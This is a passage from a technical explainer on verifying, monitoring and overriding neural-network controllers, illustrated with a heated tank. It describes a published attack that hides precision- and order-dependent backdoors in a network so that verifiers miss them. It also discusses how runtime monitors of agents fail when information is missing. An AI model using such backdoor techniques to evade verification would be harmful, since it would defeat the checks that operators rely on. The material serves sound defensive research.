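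Reachability analysis examines the network and the plant together. The tool starts with a set of possible states and bounds the commands the network could give in those states. From these, it computes a set that contains every state the plant could be in at the next decision, then repeats the process from that set. If none of the sets touches the unsafe region, the system is safe for the period covered.

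The computed sets are usually larger than the true ones, and the excess can compound from step to step. If the one-neuron controller runs the tank from a starting temperature between 78 and 82 °C, substituting its formula into the tank equation gives T(next) = 0.15T + 68 + d. The true range after one minute is 79.2 to 80.8 °C, and it keeps shrinking towards roughly 79.4 to 80.6 °C.

Suppose a tool keeps separate ranges for temperature and power. The power lies between 3 and 5 kW, so the tool must allow for 5 kW at 82 °C, although the network outputs 5 kW only at 78 °C. The tool's upper bound on the temperature is 83.8 °C after one minute, 86.8 °C after two and 91.7 °C after three. The tank actually stays below 90 °C, but the analysis can no longer prove it.

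Many tools use zonotopes to keep the quantities linked. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines a zonotope as a centre point plus a set of fixed directions, each scaled by a factor between −1 and 1. Here the temperature is 80 + 2e and the power is 4 − e, where e is the same number between −1 and 1 in both. The next temperature is 80 + 1.8e − 1.5e + d, or 80 + 0.3e + d, which gives the true range of 79.2 to 80.8 °C. Neurons that may be active or inactive and curved plant equations don't fit this form exactly, so the tool adds a term to cover each error, and these terms accumulate over many steps.

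*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compared four reachability tools on 12 systems with neural network controllers. One of the tools, CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, verified 14 of 23 problems, found violations in seven and left two undecided. For one of the 14, balancing a pole on a cart, CORA had to shrink the range of starting states to 40% of its intended size in each dimension. It verified a quadrotor with 12 state variables, whose controller has three layers of 64 neurons, in 33 seconds.

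The accumulation was worst in a spacecraft docking problem, where a controller with two layers of 256 neurons makes one decision a second for 40 seconds. Simulated runs looked stable, but the computed set grew uncontrollably and CORA could neither prove nor disprove the property. Verification time also depends on how the network was trained. CORA verified a robot's standard navigation controller in 412 seconds, but needed only 2.3 seconds for one of the same size trained on sets of inputs instead of single points. Plant operators who intend to verify a controller should therefore plan for verification before training it.

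The longest period in the competition was the docking problem's 40 seconds, but a heater runs for years. A proof over a short period extends to all time if every state the system can be in at the end lies inside the set of starting states. For the tank, one minute's analysis with zonotopes is enough, because the final range of 79.2 to 80.8 °C lies inside the starting range of 78 to 82 °C.

### A certificate for heating and cooling

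Buildings are harder to verify than the tank because nobody has a short equation for them. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026) certified a trained policy for eight zones, modelled on eight experimental houses in Ben Guerir, Morocco. Every ten minutes the policy, a network with two layers of 128 neurons, reads 84 values, such as temperatures, weather and occupancy, and chooses a heating and a cooling setpoint for each zone. The rule requires every zone to stay between 20 and 26 °C. All of the work used EnergyPlus, a building simulator.

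The certificate relies on Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change. If a function has a Lipschitz constant of 8, changing its input by 0.1 changes its output by at most 0.8. For each recorded state, the next temperature is known. If every possible state is close to a recorded one, the constants limit how much their next temperatures can differ, so the recorded next temperatures plus a safety buffer cover all possible next temperatures.

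| Source of difference | Lipschitz constant | Distance to recorded data | Part of the buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zone temperatures | 34.616 | 0.0107 | 0.372 °C |
| Weather, occupancy and other readings | 309.970 | 0.00089 | 0.277 °C |
| The policy's choice of setpoints | 13.517 × 8.298 | 0.00296 | 0.332 °C |
| Disturbances | 160.282 | 0.00010 | 0.016 °C |

The buffer is the sum of the four parts, 0.997 °C. The theorem requires the buffer to be smaller than 3 °C, which is half the width of the comfort band. It also requires every recorded next temperature to be at least one buffer away from both limits, that is, between 20.997 and 25.003 °C. The reported safety margin of 3.0 − 0.997 = 2.003 °C is how far the buffer falls below the 3 °C maximum. It does not mean that the rooms stay two degrees away from the limits.

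The network's part of this calculation is reliable. A method called LipSDP derives the constant 8.298 from the network's weights. This constant is a true upper bound, and it is 58% lower than the bound obtained by multiplying the layers' separate bounds.

The building's part is much weaker. The team estimated the building's constants as the largest rates of change in the recorded data, but the data may have missed a steeper change. They also measured the distance to recorded data as the largest gap between any recorded state and its nearest recorded neighbour, which doesn't show that the data cover every state. For example, recordings at 21.00, 21.01, 24.00 and 24.01 °C each have a neighbour 0.01 degrees away, but a room at 22.5 °C is 1.49 degrees from the nearest one. Covering all combinations of eight zone temperatures at the stated distance of 0.0107 °C would take more than 10¹⁹ recordings,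 but a simulated year contains only 52,560 decisions.

The second condition also needs better evidence. Ziadi and colleagues support it by reporting that all temperatures stayed between 20 and 26 °C over the year, but the theorem requires the narrower band.

The certified policy also differs from the ones behind the paper's headline results. The original policy left the comfort band in 15.4% of time steps, compared with 46.6% for a rule-based controller, and another learned policy cut energy use by 27.6%. For the certificate, the team retrained the original policy with 99% of the weight on comfort, because policies that save more energy operate closer to the limits and react more sharply. The result is best read as a demonstration of the method on a simulated building. Certifying a controller for a real building would require constants derived from physics or a probabilistic guarantee.

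### From the proof to the device

Even a flawless proof applies to a network that calculates with exact real numbers, while the device in the plant rounds. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 because the format cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1, while 64-bit arithmetic gives the correct answer, 1. The order of operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both formats. Compilers and accelerators reorder sums to save time, and the order can vary from run to run.

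Szász and colleagues used these differences to build an attack. They took a network that reads handwritten digits and added neurons that detect how the device calculates. One altered network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another switched between the same two figures when the number of images processed together changed from ten to one, on the same graphics processor and software. They then ran ten verifier configurations on the altered networks. All ten missed both the precision backdoor and the best-hidden of the backdoors that depend on the order of addition.

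This is a danger for a plant that buys a trained network from a supplier it doesn't fully trust, but rounding need not invalidate ordinary proofs. *TAO* (2025) gives the standard limit on the rounding error of a sum of n terms, which in 32-bit arithmetic is very nearly (n − 1) × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of the terms' absolute values. For 128 terms whose absolute values add up to 100, the error is below 0.001, whatever order the device adds them in. For 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ the limit is 4, which is large enough to allow a backdoor. Engineers can compute this limit for each neuron, reject networks with enormous weights that cancel out, and prove a slightly stricter rule than they need, such as a limit of 4.2 kW instead of 4.3 kW.

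Researchers have begun to target the deployed network directly. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses rounding in certificates that use Lipschitz constants. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests general software verifiers on the code that implements a network, after earlier attempts had mixed results. Under new rules for the 2026 competition, the organisers run every claimed counterexample in one fixed software version. They don't use a counterexample to overrule another tool's proof if it violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline verdicts repeatable but doesn't make them valid on other devices.

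Szász and colleagues offer no finished solution, but they say one is possible if the device always performs the same operations in the same order. Bound propagation is then sound if it uses the device's order, precision and rounding. A small microcontroller that runs one fixed program comes much closer to meeting this condition than a shared cloud server does.

To save memory on microcontrollers, engineers often store weights as small integers. This quantization changes the network far more than 32-bit rounding does. Suppose the nearest value to 0.5 that the tank's controller can store is 0.49. At 80.5 °C the power is then 44 − 0.49 × 80.5 = 4.56 kW instead of 3.75 kW, which breaks the 4.3 kW rule. This tank would still stay below 90 °C, but the proof no longer shows it. The remedy is to verify the quantized network. Integer arithmetic helps because a sum of integers is the same in any order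 unless it overflows, and Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a way to obtain proofs that hold on the device.

A proof about the network, unlike the interlock's proof, must be redone after retraining because the new weights define a different function. Verifying a small controller may take only seconds, so a plant can rerun the verifier after each update and have the gateway reject any weight file whose digital fingerprint doesn't match a verified one. This check doesn't work for a component that keeps learning while it runs, because there is no pause between changing its weights and using them.

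### Why language models are out of reach

Nobody can yet prove such a rule for a whole language model, partly because the set of possible text inputs can't be described as compactly as a temperature range, which is a single interval. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length, and that a verifier that can only run the model may have to try them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token inputs. Proofs become practical only for inputs with a formal structure, such as the sentences of a small grammar.

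Methods that analyze a network's internals don't need to try every input, but their bounds loosen with each layer, and the competition's tools already have difficulty with transformers of 70,000 parameters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters. Its certificates cover attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the others, in one of the first two layers. They apply to small changes around five sample inputs and don't cover the model's output text.

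Verifiers can prove properties of small networks attached to a language model. One competition test uses a two-layer classifier that flags certain sentences, such as a user asking whether they are talking to a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier checks whether every point in a box around a sentence and its rewordings gets the same label. The two leading tools settled all 1,080 problems, and in 662 of them they found a point that the classifier got wrong. Even a successful proof does not verify the language model itself, which may map a new rewording to a point outside the box.

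If a language-model agent controls the tank's heater, engineers can't prove in advance that its commands are safe, so they have to check each one as it arrives. The set of unsafe outputs is hard to define for free text, but a heater command is a single number with a known limit.

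## Monitoring a running device

A runtime monitor needs the measurements and the commands, but no access to the inside of the learned component. Unlike a proof about a network's weights, it therefore works the same way whether a small network or a language-model agent sets the heater power.

### From a rule to a monitor

While a device is running, the observations so far may not settle whether it will keep a rule, so a monitor needs more than two verdicts. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, uses three. Given the observations so far, the verdict is "kept" if the rule holds in every possible future, "broken" if it fails in every possible future, and "undecided" otherwise.

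Take the tank's response rule: whenever T exceeds 85 °C, heater power must fall below 2 kW within two minutes. A tool first reduces each reading to the two comparisons in the rule. It then compiles the rule to a Moore machine, which has a finite set of states, a starting state, a table that gives the next state for each input, and an output for each state. One reading of low power meets every open deadline at once, so the machine has to track only the oldest deadline. Four states are enough:

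| Current state | Next state if power is below 2 kW | If power is 2 kW or more and T ≤ 85 | If power is 2 kW or more and T > 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline (start) | No deadline | No deadline | 2 minutes left |
| 2 minutes left | No deadline | 1 minute left | 1 minute left |
| 1 minute left | No deadline | Broken | Broken |
| Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |

The output is "broken" in the last state and "undecided" in the other three. At each reading the monitor looks up the next state and forgets the reading. Here it runs on the earlier four-reading trace, extended by four minutes:

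| Minute | T (°C) | Power (kW) | State after the reading | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 8 | No deadline | Undecided |
| 1 | 86 | 6.7 | 2 minutes left | Undecided |
| 2 | 89.5 | 1 | No deadline | Undecided |
| 3 | 84 | 4 | No deadline | Undecided |
| 4 | 83.6 | 6 | No deadline | Undecided |
| 5 | 86.2 | 4 | 2 minutes left | Undecided |
| 6 | 85.6 | 4 | 1 minute left | Undecided |
| 7 | 85.0 | 4 | Broken | Broken |

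The machine never outputs "kept", because three bad readings in a row can break the rule at any time. As with any "always" rule, a monitor can confirm it for good only with knowledge from outside the trace, and the verdict is only as reliable as that knowledge. In one of Bollig's examples, either an error or a harmless event occurs once, and nothing else ever happens. After the harmless event, the monitor can safely report that no error will occur. If someone permanently disconnects the tank's heater, its power stays at zero, so a response rule that is still unbroken is kept for good.

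*On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) shows that the form of a rule can determine in advance what a monitor can detect. The result applies to metric temporal logic, which puts deadlines on events, and depends on each "until" that has no deadline, including "eventually", which is a special case of "until". If all of these operators are inside an odd number of negations, a monitor can detect every violation. If all are inside an even number, it can detect every case where the rule is conclusively satisfied. "Always" means "not eventually not", so the response rule has one such operator inside one negation, and a monitor can detect every violation. "T returns to at least 60 °C again and again" has one operator inside one negation and another inside two, so it meets neither condition.

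Compiling a long rule can take a lot of time and memory. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) points out that one step in the standard construction can enlarge the automaton exponentially. Tools for numerical signals often use buffers instead. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, generate monitors with the open-source library RTAMT. Each timed operator stores only as many past readings as its deadline covers, and processing each new reading takes a fixed amount of computation.

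### The main kinds of monitor

Monitors differ in what they need, what they can detect and whether they return a verdict or only a score:

| Kind | Needs | Detects | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event-based first-order monitor (MonPoly) | Time-stamped events that name devices and values | Patterns across several devices | Logical verdict, with the devices involved |
| Stream-based monitor (RTLola) | Streams of readings and a clock | Limits on computed values, missing readings | Logical verdict and statistics |
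| Online STL monitor (RTAMT) | Numerical signals | Broken limits and deadlines | Robustness score, whose sign gives a logical verdict |
| Predictive monitor | Signals and a model of the plant | Violations that lie ahead | Forecast |
| Out-of-distribution detector | The training data or a summary of it | Inputs unlike the training data | Score only |

A first-order rule can contain variables that stand for devices. For a site with many tanks, an engineer could write "raise an alarm if three different tanks receive more than 8 kW within one minute". This rule might expose a faulty update to the learned component. *A Variety of Request-Response Specifications* (2025) recommends MonPoly because it handles past and future operators, deadlines and data, but warns that it sometimes rejects a rule as not monitorable and that the reason is hard to find. MonPoly's clock also advances only when an event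 arrives, so if every device goes silent just after a deadline starts running, MonPoly gives no verdict when the deadline passes.

RTLola can run on a fixed clock, so it can report a missing reading on time. An RTLola program consists of input streams, output streams calculated from them, and trigger conditions. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020) describes a program that monitors an aircraft's altimeter. Once a second, it averages the last two minutes of height readings and subtracts the current height, using an amount of memory fixed in advance. The same program could compare the tank's temperature with its recent average. *FPGA Stream-Monitoring of Real-time Properties* (2020) compiles RTLola programs to run on small reprogrammable chips that draw less than 2 watts.

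An online STL monitor returns the robustness value. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) treats a value of exactly zero as inconclusive. For a rule with a deadline, the monitor may have to wait until the deadline has passed to return the final value. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) makes this delay explicit by rewriting such rules to refer only to the past.

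Yang and Wang tested an STL monitor on a neural network that detects pedestrians in a driving simulator. Their rule required a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames while a pedestrian was within 30 metres. The monitor used less than 1 MB of memory and under 0.1% of the network's processor time. It raised no false alarm in 100 normal runs. In 100 runs with rain, glare, fog or obstacles, the network failed 31 times without any error message, and the monitor caught 29 of the failures. In the other two, the network confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and no rule prohibited this. The proposed remedy is a rule that a real pedestrian must never be labelled a statue. However, a car on the road can't check that rule without a second, independent way of recognising pedestrians.

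Predictive monitors try to warn before a violation. *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Schirmer, 2025) describes one that estimates how soon a drone could leave its permitted area. For the tank at minute 0, with 80 °C and 8 kW, the tank equation predicts 86 °C after one minute and 91.4 °C after two if the power stays the same. A predictive monitor would therefore warn two minutes ahead. In the trace, the learned component cut the power itself and the temperature peaked at 89.5 °C, so the warning would have been a false alarm. A forecast depends on the plant model and on an assumption about future commands.

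An out-of-distribution detector scores how unusual an input is and raises an alarm when the score reaches a level that engineers choose. It needs no safety rule. If a network trained in a 20 °C room controls a tank in a freezing shed, a high score is a useful warning. But the detector can raise an alarm over a harmless input, and it can miss a dangerous fault, such as a thermometer stuck at 60 °C, when the reading is an ordinary one. Yang and Wang object that such detectors depend on the model and the dataset and give no deterministic guarantee about a requirement. These detectors are best used alongside a rule-based monitor, to show when the learned component is outside the conditions it was tested in.

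### Layered monitoring of IoT devices

A monitor on one device can't detect a pattern that spans several devices, while sending every message to the cloud takes bandwidth and time. Three studies from October 2026, all led by Nikolaos Kekatos, divide the monitoring between layers. The studies focus on security, so their rules describe suspicious messages.

*Hierarchical Security Monitoring for Edge-IoT* (Kekatos, Chintri and colleagues, 2026) places a stream monitor beside each device and MonPoly at the gateway. The device monitor checks the size, content, time order and rate of messages, and sends the gateway one verdict every five seconds. Its four possible verdicts grade the number of suspicious messages in those five seconds and don't describe all possible futures. The gateway checks whether three devices each sent several doubtful verdicts within a minute. The test data came from 12 emulated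 devices, seven of them attackers, and contained 359 messages in 76 five-second windows.

| Windows flagged | Device monitors alone | With the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Oversized messages | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| False timestamps | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Flooding | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Coordinated mixed attack | 12 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Clean traffic (false alarms) | 8 of 34 | 8 of 34 |

The gateway added only two windows to the total. A simple check that flagged any window with one bad message did exactly as well as the device monitors. The gateway was mainly useful for linking the attackers. At its strictest setting, its six alerts identified three real attackers and no clean devices. A looser setting achieved this on a second trace, so a plant would have to tune the rule to its own traffic.

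*Hybrid Hierarchical Runtime Verification for Edge-IoT Security*, by Kekatos, Chintri and colleagues (2026), adds a cloud layer that runs MonPoly and RTLola side by side. In ten minutes, 15 emulated devices sent 6,872 messages, from which the cloud layer reported 137 incidents, all naming only real attackers. RTLola produced 30 of them, using a rule that a normal message must follow an oversized one within five seconds. This rule is meant to catch an attacker that makes one malicious request and goes silent. However, 20 of the 30 incidents came from a device that sent oversized messages 4 to 10 seconds apart, so many of these silences may have been ordinary gaps between messages.

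The checks were fast. In the two-layer study, each message took about 0.5 microseconds at the device and each verdict about 1 microsecond at the gateway. The three-layer system, written partly in Python, averaged 57 microseconds per message at the device layer and 711 at the gateway. Its cloud layer took 1.7 seconds on average to turn an alert into an incident, and at most 5 seconds. All these figures are from laptop-class computers that emulated the devices, and neither study measured the monitors' memory use. A cheap microcontroller would run the checks more slowly, but a heater that receives one command a minute leaves plenty of time for them.

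The third study, *A Resilient Runtime-Verification Fabric for Security Monitoring of Critical Edge-IoT Infrastructure* (2026), deals with messages that never reach the monitor. Its system attaches a record of completeness to each verdict and changes "no violation" to "unknown" when it detects missing evidence. In a test with seven incidents and deliberate faults, the full system preserved all seven incidents, while a simple shared log preserved one. The team also replayed network records from a water-supply control system, in which six of 14 sources were attackers. Precision and recall were both 0.83, which corresponds to finding five attackers and wrongly flagging one other source.

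These results don't show that the monitors would prevent a physical accident, because the rules cover messages and not the state of the tank. A correctly formatted command for 10 kW, sent on time while the tank is at 85 °C, breaks no rule, while an oversized message breaks one even if the tank stays at a steady 80 °C. To use the same layers for physical rules, a plant would have to add temperatures, valve positions and power readings to the data and test the rules again.

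### A command without its effect

Suppose the learned component commands 0 kW, but a faulty heater keeps drawing 4 kW. A monitor that receives only commands will wrongly report that the response rule is satisfied. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) gives the exact condition for avoiding this error: any two traces that look the same to the monitor must have the same correct verdict. A working heater and a stuck one can receive identical commands, so no analysis of the commands alone can distinguish them.

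The next thermometer reading can show that the heater has stayed on after being switched off. With the heater off, a tank at 84 °C can be at most 0.9 × 84 + 2 + 0.5 = 78.1 °C a minute later, but if 4 kW is still flowing, it will be at least 83.1 °C. A leak of up to about 0.67 kW can stay hidden because the half-degree disturbance can mask its effect. On its own, such a leak would only hold the tank near 30 °C, which would not break the vapour rule. A power meter on the heater would detect the leak.

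Bollig distinguishes three kinds of hidden fault: those that always show within a fixed time, those that eventually show but with no limit on the delay, and those that never show. Engineers can use a model to find out which kind a fault is before they install the monitor. A safety function needs faults to show within a fixed time, because a fault with no limit on its delay may not show until after an accident.

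Ferrando's tests on software agents show that removing information from a monitor can let improper actions through or block proper ones. The rule in the tests allowed an agent to send a report only after someone had approved that incident. With full information, two monitors together blocked all six improper reports and allowed both proper ones. When one monitor no longer received the incident's identifier, one improper report got through. When it no longer received the approvals, the system blocked both proper reports.

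### Detection after the last moment to act

A monitor can correctly report a violation but do so too late to prevent it. If the learned component keeps the heater at 10 kW from 86 °C, the tank passes its 90 °C limit within a minute, as in the earlier example, and reaches 102 °C after two. The response-rule monitor, as designed, reports a violation only then, when the tank is already 12 degrees over its limit. The last chance to prevent this was at 86 °C, before the heater received the command, because any power above 6.7 kW could take the tank past 90 °C within a minute under the worst disturbance.

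The alarm threshold therefore has to allow for the time between a reading and the response. If the heater switches off as soon as a reading exceeds the threshold, 80.5 °C is low enough, as the interlock proof showed. If the response takes one minute longer, the tank may spend two minutes at full power after its last acceptable reading. From a temperature T, the worst case is then

0.9 × (0.9T + 17.5) + 17.5 = 0.81T + 33.25

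which stays at or below 90 only if T is at most about 70 °C. One minute of delay lowers the threshold by ten degrees, to below the tank's normal working temperature of 80 °C. Such a monitor would sound constantly during normal operation.

To prevent a harmful command, a monitor has to hold it until the verdict is ready. Ferrando measured this delay for software agents and found that the first monitor added about 0.28 milliseconds to a call, while eight monitors added 0.87 milliseconds. These test monitors returned their verdicts immediately, so the figures cover only the delay from the surrounding software. Even so, the tank could easily tolerate the wait. The cloud layer's average of 1.7 seconds would also fit between the tank's commands, but would be far too slow for a machine that adjusts its motors every few milliseconds.

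### Alarms that operators switch off

False alarms do harm even if nothing breaks. Yang and Wang warn that a car that brakes for no reason creates a new danger and loses its users' trust. In a plant, operators will probably mute the alarm or disconnect the monitor, so it can't alert them to a real violation.

Monitors check so often that even a small error rate produces many false alarms. The two-layer study wrongly flagged eight of 34 clean windows. At that rate, one device would raise a false alarm about every 21 seconds, or some 4,000 times a day. The second trace had one false alarm in 23 clean windows, which would still mean about 750 a day. These samples are small, but both rates are far higher than operators could accept. Even no false alarms in 100 runs wouldn't show that a monitor is reliable enough, since a true rate of up to about 3% could plausibly produce that result.

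False alarms are a bigger problem when accidents are rare. If a monitor reads a tank's temperature once a minute and gives a false alarm on one reading in 1,000, it gives about 526 false alarms a year. If the tank starts to overheat once a year, an operator who ignores every alarm is right more than 99% of the time.

A common remedy for false alarms is to require several bad readings before raising an alarm, but this delays detection. For the tank, waiting for a second reading adds the same one-minute delay as a slow response, which again lowers the safe threshold to 70 °C. Removing the cause is better. All eight false alarms in the two-layer study arose because the log recorded time in whole seconds, so two messages in the same second appeared to have no gap between them. Kekatos and colleagues found that changing the minimum permitted gap made no difference, but that finer timestamps would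 eliminate these alarms.

A correct alarm can also be useless. At minute 7 of the tank trace, the monitor reported a broken rule, although the temperature was 85.0 °C and falling. Operators who receive many such alarms will soon ignore them, so engineers should rewrite the rule to describe the danger more closely. They should also keep early warnings separate from the interlock, so that muting a warning doesn't disable the interlock.

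## Overriding an unsafe decision: fallback controllers, shields and safety filters

A monitor that reports a tank has overheated is too late to protect anyone standing beside it. A program must check each command before it reaches the heater and replace the unsafe ones. Its designer must decide which commands to block and what to send instead. The 80.5 °C interlock replaces every command with zero when the tank is above that temperature, which is safe but crude. Finer methods override the learned component less, but they all depend on knowing which states the system can still recover from.

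### Below the limit but beyond rescue

A system can be within its limits when an accident is already unavoidable, as when a car is approaching an obstacle too fast to stop in time. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that meets the limits now, from the safe set, which contains the states from which a controller can keep the system within those limits.

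A safe set must be invariant under suitable control, meaning that for every state in the set, at least one available command keeps the next state in the set, whatever the disturbance. A controller that always picks such a command keeps the system in the set. The largest such set within the limits is the viability kernel, and no controller can guarantee safety from a state outside it.

For the original tank, the viability kernel contains every temperature up to 90 °C, because "heater off" is safe from all of them. Now give the tank a heater whose heat arrives one minute late, perhaps because it has to warm a thick steel jacket first. If p is the power commanded a minute ago, the next temperature is

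T(next) = 0.9T + 2 + 1.5p + d

The new command u is missing from this equation because it affects only the minute after. The thermometer alone no longer describes the state of the tank, and the controller also has to remember p. At T = 85 °C, the heat already on its way makes all the difference:

| Command a minute ago | Highest possible temperature in one minute | Limit on the new command |
|---|---|---|
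| 0 kW | 79 °C | None (10 kW is safe) |
| 4 kW | 85 °C | 7.3 kW |
| 7 kW | 89.5 °C | 4.6 kW |
| 10 kW | 94 °C | No command is safe |

In the last row the tank may reach 94 °C even if the controller switches the heater off at once. In the row above, the tank may reach 89.5 °C, and a minute later

0.9 × 89.5 + 2 + 1.5u + 0.5 = 83.05 + 1.5u

This stays at or below 90 only if u is at most about 4.6 kW. In general, the viability kernel of the delayed tank contains the states with T ≤ 90 and 0.9T + 1.5p ≤ 87.5.

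The old interlock doesn't protect this tank. At 80.5 °C with 10 kW on its way, it would still allow another 10 kW, and the tank could reach 98.5 °C two minutes later. An interlock that uses only the temperature would have to trip at about 70 °C, like the slow alarm described earlier. A check that also uses p can be much less restrictive. With the tank at 80 °C on a steady 4 kW, it can allow even a full-power command, because the temperature will be at most 80.5 °C after one minute and 89.95 °C after two.

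Unsafe decisions are harder to override in an artificial pancreas, which measures blood sugar and doses insulin, because no command can take back a dose. In the simulated one in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the strongest safety measure is to turn off the pump, so the check has to predict how low blood sugar could fall with the pump off.

### Switching to a fallback controller

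Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture so that engineers could try out new controllers on safety-critical equipment. It combines an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple fallback controller, and a decision module that chooses between them. Before operation, engineers determine the recoverable region, the set of states from which the fallback keeps the system safe. At each decision, the module predicts the next state under the untrusted controller's proposed command. If that state is in the recoverable region, the module passes the command on; otherwise, the fallback takes over.

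On the original tank, the fallback is "heater off" and the recoverable region is T ≤ 90. At 85 °C, a proposed 10 kW could bring the tank to 94 °C, so the module sends 0 kW instead. The module has to predict the temperature because, if it waited for the tank to leave the region, it would act a minute too late. The engineers have to verify the fallback and the decision module but, as with the interlock, not the learned component.

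In the original design, the untrusted controller stayed disabled until a person re-enabled it. Returning control automatically is more useful, but doing so too soon causes rapid switching. Suppose the learned component proposes 10 kW every minute and the module returns control as soon as the next command is safe. Full power is safe up to about 80.5 °C, so the tank heats past that point, cools for a minute or two and heats again. The heater switches on or off almost every minute, which wears out its contactor. If the module waits until the tank is below 70 °C, the heater runs for two minutes and stays off for three. The gap between the two thresholds is called hysteresis.

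Phan and colleagues propose two rules for returning control to the learned controller. The module can simulate that controller for a number of steps and hand back control only if no new takeover would follow, or it can wait until the system is far enough from the switching boundary. Neither rule affects safety, because the module still checks every command after the learned controller resumes.

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built Simplex systems around two neural networks on real machines. One network balanced an inverted pendulum. The decision module computed an instability index from the angles and speeds. The index was 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region from which a simple linear controller was guaranteed to recover. This fallback controller took over when the index reached 1 and returned control to the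 network when it fell below 0.1. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the fallback steadied it and the network then resumed control.

The pendulum needed a command every 4 milliseconds, and the round trip to the network took up to 3.98 milliseconds. To save time, the team left out the one-step prediction, although they say a guarantee requires it. They relied instead on their estimate of the recoverable region being much smaller than the real one, as it seemed to be in every test. This is a reasonable engineering judgement, but it means the system's safety is no longer proven.

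The other network drove a small rover along a corridor. Here the decision module used distances from a laser scanner. As the rover approached an obstacle, the module capped its speed at 1.5 metres per second, then at 1 metre per second, and finally stopped it until a person acknowledged the stop. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, the module ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds. In a simulated attack, the team doubled the network's speed commands. The caps slowed the rover in the bends, and it finished the course without a collision.

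These are demonstrations and don't provide failure rates. Both machines also ran the network and the safety software on one board, in two strictly separated software environments. The separation keeps a crash or break-in on the network's side from spreading to the safety software, but a board failure could still disable both (a common-cause failure).

### Shields as games

A shield also blocks unsafe actions, but engineers don't have to design a fallback for it. A program computes the permitted actions in advance by treating safety as a game between the controller, which chooses the commands, and the environment, which chooses the worst disturbance each time. The controller wins if it can satisfy the safety rule forever.

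To solve the game, the program starts with all states that satisfy the rule. It then removes every state in which each available command lets the environment force the system out of the set. Each removal can leave other states without a safe command, so the program repeats this step until there are no more states to remove. The remaining states form the viability kernel of the model. In each of them, the shield allows every command that can't lead out of the kernel and blocks the rest.

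For the delayed tank, the program needs only one round of removals. It discards the states in which heat already commanded could push the tank past 90 °C, such as 85 °C after a 10 kW command. In every other state, "heater off" keeps the tank at or below 90 °C in the next minute and leaves no more heat to arrive, so the program removes no other states. If the heater accepts only whole kilowatts, the shield for 85 °C after a 7 kW command allows 0 to 4 kW.

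*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes software that computes shields offline and stores them for use during operation. The software can apply a shield before or after the learned component chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the component a list of permitted actions, while a post-shield replaces an unsafe choice and so also works with components that can't accept a list. The software can also permit actions whose risk stays below a chosen probability.

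Looking up the answer takes little time while the plant runs, but the model has to be finite. Temperatures from 20 to 90 °C in steps of 0.1 °C, combined with 11 possible earlier commands, give the delayed tank 7,711 states, which a table can easily hold. The program must treat each step as its hottest temperature, or rounding could make an unsafe command look safe. The eight-zone building that Ziadi and colleagues studied has too many states for such a table. At the same resolution, its comfort band from 20 to 26 °C contains about 2 × 10¹⁴ combinations of zone temperatures.

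Designers therefore keep only the features that matter for safety. Pranger and Könighofer say that this takes considerable effort and skill, and that specifying the model is the main task left to users of their software.

### The smallest safe correction

When Simplex rejects a 10 kW command at 85 °C, the heater drops to zero although several kilowatts would have been safe. A safety filter instead finds the safe command closest to the proposed one. For the original tank it solves

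minimise (u − 10)² subject to 0 ≤ u ≤ 10 and 0.9 × 85 + 2 + 1.5u + 0.5 ≤ 90

The last condition reduces to 1.5u ≤ 11, so the filter sends about 7.3 kW. The filter takes the smaller of two numbers when there is one command, but with several actuators it solves a quadratic program, which means minimising a sum of squares under linear conditions.

Many filters take their conditions from a control barrier function. This is a function h of the state that is zero or positive inside an invariant set and negative outside it. Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs (2022), in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation*, state the usual condition for continuous time as

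dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far inside the set, h may fall quickly. At the boundary h is zero, so it may not fall at all. The tank's barrier function is its margin, h = 90 − T, and for one decision a minute the matching condition is

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(now)

with γ between 0 and 1. The choice γ = 1 allows the tank to use up its whole margin in one minute, which gives the 7.3 kW above. With γ = 0.5, at least half of the five-degree margin must remain, and the limit falls to about 5.7 kW.

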